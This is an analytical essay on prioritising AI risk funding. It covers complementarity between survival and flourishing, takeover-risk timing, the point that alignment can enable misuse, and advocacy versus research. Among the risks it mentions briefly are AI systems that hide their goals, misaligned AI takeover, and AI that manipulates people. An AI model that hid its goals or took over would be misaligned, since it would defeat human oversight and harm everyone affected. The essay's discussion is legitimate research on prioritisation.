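Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $351 million to over $1 billion, but technical work won't necessarily provide three times as much protection. The funder encourages organisations to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can attract top talent, so part of the increase goes towards higher prices. Commitments also cover different periods. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will get more than $70 million over two years.

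Money may not be the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

Budgets and headcounts measure inputs, so they cannot show which route is least protected. The better-funded route may still be less protected if each dollar spent there achieves much less. To find out, a donor needs evidence about results, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, whether tests would detect a system that hides its goals, and whether any authority could stop an unsafe release.

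## Applied comparisons: where analysts adjusted for complementarity and where they did not

Analysts who compare work on different AI risks rarely have good evidence about the results of that work, so they mostly rely on rough guesses about risk, progress and spending. Some still adjust for complementarity, either in a formula or in words, and in a few cases the adjustment changes their conclusion.

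### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell made the most explicit comparison. They asked whether people who care about the long-term future should try to prevent existential catastrophe this century or improve the future that follows if humanity avoids one. Their formula is

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. An existential catastrophe is anything that locks in a future worth almost nothing, which includes extinction and a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals.

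The exact formula has a second term, the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future after one. MacAskill and Trammell drop it because that value is close to zero by definition. They also leave out the chance of surviving later centuries because they assume nothing we do now can change it.

Suppose S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

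An analyst who scored the two problems separately would compare a gap of 20 points with a gap of 90 and get a ratio of 4.5. The other factor of eight comes from complementarity. Better futures count in the 80 per cent of cases where humanity survives, while extra survival only secures a future worth 10 per cent of the best one. For any values of S and F, the ratio is

[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

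The ratio is 1.9 if S is 65 per cent and F is 50 per cent, and 9,801 if S is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent. MacAskill and Trammell settle on about 100. In the 36-fold case, according to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

These ratios compare equal shares of the two problems. Other measures of progress give very different results for the same S and F. The gains below are in percentage points of the value of the best feasible future.

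| Progress on either factor | Gain if made on Surviving | Gain if made on Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its present level | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| One percentage point | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 1% of the distance to 100% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |

The first row is the Cobb–Douglas case, where the choice between two factors with equal elasticities depends only on their budgets. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the last row because it fits Cotton-Barratt's definition of tractability as the share of a problem solved. But closing 1 per cent of the gap raises F from 10 to 10.9 per cent, and S only from 80 to 80.2 per cent. Doubling effort may well close a much smaller share of the gap in F than in S, so anyone who uses the figure of 36 has to allow for this when estimating tractability.

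MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. A hundredfold difference in scale would then make flourishing the better choice by a wide margin, but they conclude only that it is at least roughly comparable. Their caution is reasonable, because the factors may not cancel. If flourishing is 10 times as neglected but 100 times less tractable, a 36-fold advantage in scale falls to 3.6, and the 1.9-fold advantage becomes a fivefold disadvantage.

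MacAskill and Trammell consider why spending on this work is low, rather than inferring its value from low spending alone. They argue that most people badly want to survive and will pay for it once they understand the danger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Few people care as much about putting distant resources to their best use. Low spending is informative when it results from a difference in values like this one. But MacAskill and Trammell admit that indifference also makes support harder to win, so lower tractability may offset part of the advantage in neglectedness.

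For a donor choosing among AI routes, it matters whether the model counts each one under survival or flourishing. Misaligned takeover belongs under survival, and Forethought lists human concentration of power under flourishing. But the 36-fold ratio covers everything that could make the future fall short, and power concentration is only one part of that. If preventing it completely would raise F from 10 to 15 per cent, the gain would be 4 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, which is twice the gain from removing every risk to survival rather than 36 times.

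### What readers disputed

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, summarised the case on the Effective Altruism Forum and granted that it fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. One reader who works on alignment thought that nobody who had examined the problem closely could put the risk below 10 per cent. The case holds at much higher risks than that if F is low. With F at 10 per cent, flourishing is still nine times as large a problem as survival when S is 50 per cent, and the two are equal only when S falls to 10 per cent. The estimate of F matters at least as much, since someone who puts both S and F at 50 per cent should think the two problems equally large.

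Other readers objected that surviving this century achieves little if humanity dies out in the next. MacAskill replied that later risk cancels out of the comparison, as it does between two AI routes in Thorstad's model. He thought that work that reduced later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on flourishing. One reader answered that settling other planets might protect humanity for much longer without making anyone wiser.

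The model also assumes that F is positive. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because people create vast numbers of digital minds and mistreat them, raising S does harm. One reader concluded that improving the future is the safer aim. Another replied that specific ways of improving it are uncertain too, since giving digital minds legal rights might protect them but might also let them outvote humans.

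The objection that changes the numbers most is that S and F are correlated. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. The averages are still 10 per cent for F and 20 per cent for the risk. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes that could be averted are in the badly run world, so averting one saves a future worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best one. In this example, the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

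The correlation might also be reversed. A reader argued that competition between companies and between countries makes AI more dangerous but has produced much of human progress, so a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe could turn out very well. If we swap the two risks in the example, the ratio falls to about 20. Flourishing is still the larger problem in both versions, so the main remaining uncertainty is tractability.

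In the same discussion, MacAskill concluded that complementarity can favour concentrated power. Suppose that a near-best future requires two things to go right, each with a 50 per cent chance. The chance of both is 25 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if a single ruler would get either both right or both wrong. MacAskill felt torn about this conclusion and said he shared the usual presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies.

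### Which future an averted takeover saves

A rough research note applies a similar product to a different choice, whether to plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the note, the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover, and the value of improving that future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

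The note estimates the value of a future without takeover using guesses about the chance of passing four further hurdles. Each guess assumes that the world has passed the earlier hurdles.

| Hurdle | First author, 2027 | First author, 2035 | Second author, 2027 | Second author, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
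| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Society reflects well and combines its views well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

By the first author's estimates, averting takeover is worth about 30 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario. By the second author's, it is worth about 50 per cent more. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, someone should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points in that scenario as in the 2035 one. The authors thought that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably could, but they advised funders to plan for dates nearer 2035, because large sums take time to turn into useful projects.

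The second author's products are only a quarter or a fifth as large as the first author's. This difference hardly affects the choice of date, because most of it applies to every scenario, but it would matter a great deal in a choice between kinds of work. Removing one point of takeover risk in the 2027 scenario is worth 0.21 points to the first author and 0.044 to the second. But a given improvement in the future is worth the same to both if they agree on the chance of takeover.

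The note also explains how other people's spending changes these values. If AI develops slowly, governments and philanthropists will spend more on preventing takeover. Their spending will use up many of the best opportunities for that work, but it will also make an improved future more likely to last. The calculation therefore includes dependence between routes from the start. The resulting differences of 30 and 50 per cent rest on guesses and are small compared with a tenfold gap in funding.

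### When progress on alignment makes misuse more likely

Complementarity also matters within technical research. One forum commenter, writing about neglected parts of AI safety, distinguished debate and amplification, which can replace each other, from alignment and robustness, which cannot. The commenter thought neglecting a subfield was harmless if it had a substitute but serious if the other subfields needed it.

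The commenter suspected that inner and outer alignment are both necessary. Outer alignment means giving an AI system the right objective in training, and inner alignment means ensuring that the system adopts it. Someone replied that progress on one without the other might even be harmful, for example if better methods of designing rewards made systems more capable without making their goals safer.

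Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, examined several ways alignment work could increase risk. It might speed up AI development more than it improves safeguards, or give people a false sense of security. In what they call the "bad principal problem", the person or organisation that an AI system obeys wants to misuse it. For example, a dictator can do more with surveillance systems that reliably follow orders.

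Whether better alignment reduces misuse depends on who would misuse the system. Guest and colleagues define alignment as doing what the developer intends. If the developer acts responsibly and the danger comes from customers, better alignment reduces misuse because the system will refuse harmful requests more often. If the developer is the danger, or someone steals the model and retrains it, better alignment makes misuse easier. In 2023, people with access to a model's internal parameters could already remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

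Their "dangerous valley" problem also involves governance. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $50 billion if it caused a catastrophe, while society would gain $20 billion and lose $1 trillion. The company will release the system if the risk is below 20 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 2 per cent.

| Risk of catastrophe | Does the company release the system? | Expected result for society |
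|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | $0 |
| 10% | Yes | −$80 billion |
| 1% | Yes | +$10 billion |

Alignment work that lowers the risk from 30 to 10 per cent makes the system much safer but leaves society worse off. If regulators refused to license systems with a risk above 2 per cent, the same work would do no harm, and further progress could lower the risk enough for a release that benefits everyone. Licensing and alignment are then complements in a stronger sense than in the survival product, because without a regulator some alignment work has negative value.

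Guest and colleagues still considered alignment work very valuable overall. They also argued from neglectedness that, because companies already pay for alignment that makes products more useful, governments and foundations should favour work that mainly reduces large-scale risks. Companies underfund that work because they compete with one another, find the risks hard to measure and would bear only part of the damage. None of these reasons is evidence that the work is unlikely to succeed, so low spending is a sound reason to favour it here.

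Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argued in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a superhuman AI system must be fairly well aligned for people to misuse it catastrophically. They thought many current alignment techniques plausibly increase misuse risk, though other techniques could in principle avoid this.

To model this dependence simply, let a be the chance that the AI is aligned and m the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is a × (1 − m), again a survival product. If a is 50 per cent and m is 40 per cent, misalignment causes a catastrophe in 50 per cent of cases, misuse causes one in 20 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent go well.

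An analyst who saw only the 20 per cent figure and treated the two dangers as independent would expect a complete solution to misalignment to leave an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. The correct figure is 60 per cent, because misuse would then cause a catastrophe in 40 per cent of cases instead of 20. Alignment is still well worth funding, but solving it completely achieves less than the analyst thinks and doubles the value of reducing m.

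The choice of technique also matters. A method that raises a to 60 per cent and leaves m at 40 per cent gives a 36 per cent chance of a good outcome. A method that raises a to 70 per cent but also raises m to 50 per cent gives 35 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommended robustness, AI control methods and, especially, good governance to limit misuse. They based this conclusion on how the dangers depend on each other, without referring to budgets.

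### Research and the people who would act on it

Several analysts argue that technical research receives too much money relative to policy or advocacy. Reaching this conclusion only by comparing budgets would misapply neglectedness, but the main published arguments also give other reasons.

In a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Dickens chose advocacy over technical and policy research mainly because it was more neglected. But he also argued that research reduces risk only when governments or companies adopt its recommendations, which makes advocacy a complement to research. He thought advocacy had a reasonable chance of success, since AI regulation is popular with the American public and a California safety bill, SB 1047, had failed only because of a veto. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* similarly recommends advocacy careers because papers do not guarantee action.

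One analyst, who counted about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, explicitly treats the two roles as complements. The analyst argues that advocates should outnumber researchers because the value of each policy researcher depends on how many advocates can use the results, just as a surveyor adds a lot to a crew of 1,000 builders and very little to a crew of one.

In the Cobb–Douglas function, this means advocacy has a higher elasticity than research. The next advocate would be worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher if the two elasticities were equal, and 7.2 times as much if research had half the elasticity of advocacy. The next researcher would be worth more only if research had more than 3.6 times the elasticity of advocacy. But the count omits government employees, some of whom read research and act on it without meeting an advocate. Any number of people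 can also use the same paper. Both points make advocates less of a bottleneck than the ratio suggests.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that companies and governments are failing to use what researchers already know. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would score 59 per cent. The essay also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent in a world that tries about as hard as ours, and at 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller reduction.

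With his original figures, adopting the stronger plan would remove 38 points of risk. If the chance of adoption is 5 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 38, or 1.9 points. Advocacy that raises this chance by one percentage point reduces expected risk by 0.38 points. Research that makes the plan remove one more point of risk, if adopted, reduces expected risk by only 0.05 points. At a 50 per cent chance of adoption, the same research would reduce it by 0.5 points, more than the advocacy would. The essay's conclusion therefore holds when governments are unlikely to adopt the plan, and successful advocacy would gradually reverse it.

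This calculation gives advocacy too much credit in one respect. An agreement is valuable partly because it gives technical research more time, so some of the 38 points depend on that research succeeding. Existing practices also appear limited, since all of them together would score well short of 100 per cent on SaferAI's figures. And political will may be expensive to produce. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and treats this as a reason to hold many repeated conversations. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and warns readers to discount the argument for that reason.

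Dickens comes closer to inferring value from spending when he discusses AI and animals. He supposes that AI aligned with human values has a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly for animals. Work on this problem receives much less than 20 per cent of the money that AI safety receives, so he suggests that it may do more good per dollar. He calls this an extremely basic case. He does not misapply neglectedness, because he also considers importance and goes on to name projects that look feasible. But the 20 per cent chance applies only if the AI is aligned.

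If a good outcome requires both that AI is aligned and that it treats animals well, the results depend on the chance of alignment.

| Chance of alignment | Gain from solving alignment | Gain from solving the animal problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 4 |
| 10% | 72 points | 2 points | 36 |

With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, the next dollar in the first row does more good if spent on animals than on alignment, as long as work on animals receives less than a quarter of what alignment receives. In the second row, the threshold is about 3 per cent. The review estimates that work on animals receives less than 5 per cent of AI safety resources. Dickens's conclusion therefore holds in the first case but might not in the second, and he thinks researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment.

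In the review, Dickens set aside AI misuse, digital minds and several other problems, although he considered them more neglected than misalignment. He reasoned that work on them now adds little if advanced AI can help solve them, and that people probably have too little time to solve them if it can't. The first half of this argument treats success on alignment as a substitute for early work on the other problems, so success lowers the value of that work. In the survival product, success on alignment would raise it.

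The value of aligned AI as a substitute depends on timing. AI systems that manipulate people might arrive before systems that can protect them, and governments could not negotiate a new form of world governance in a month even with excellent advice. Dickens was unsure of his decision and thought it deserved more attention than he gave it.

### Misalignment and power concentration in 2026

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gave several reasons why people concerned with the distant future had shifted some attention from extinction and AI takeover to extreme concentration of human power. She thought alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, partly because AI systems now understand human requests well. More people also work on alignment, so each additional person is less useful there. She also thought AI was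 advancing fast enough to outpace governments but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it, and that American political institutions looked weaker than she would have expected.

Hutchinson treated progress on alignment mainly as a reason to expect less from further work on it. But if the chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each catastrophe, such progress also makes preventing power concentration more valuable. Suppose the chance of avoiding extreme power concentration stays at 80 per cent while the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The gain from solving misalignment falls from 40 percentage points to 16, and the gain from solving power concentration rises from 10 to 16, so the two problems become equal in scale.

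One participant in the discussion estimated that AI safety still receives 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as work on power concentration, and saw the shift towards power concentration partly as a correction of that imbalance. The participant also argued that the outcomes of AI and human takeovers both determine who guides the future. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a tenfold funding gap would favour work on power concentration even if misalignment were four times as large a problem.

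The same participant had surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential risk in February 2026, asking where a highly capable person should work. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. As the participant warned, the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

Hutchinson was more hesitant. She had a strong intuition that most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. A dictatorship might not last, although AI could remove one usual limit by making the dictator immortal. She also worried that she and others were following fashion, and she ended up giving power concentration only somewhat more priority than before.

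Tractability is the other reason for hesitation. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says the problem is important and neglected enough to deserve much more effort. But it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, because the field is so new and badly executed plans could backfire.
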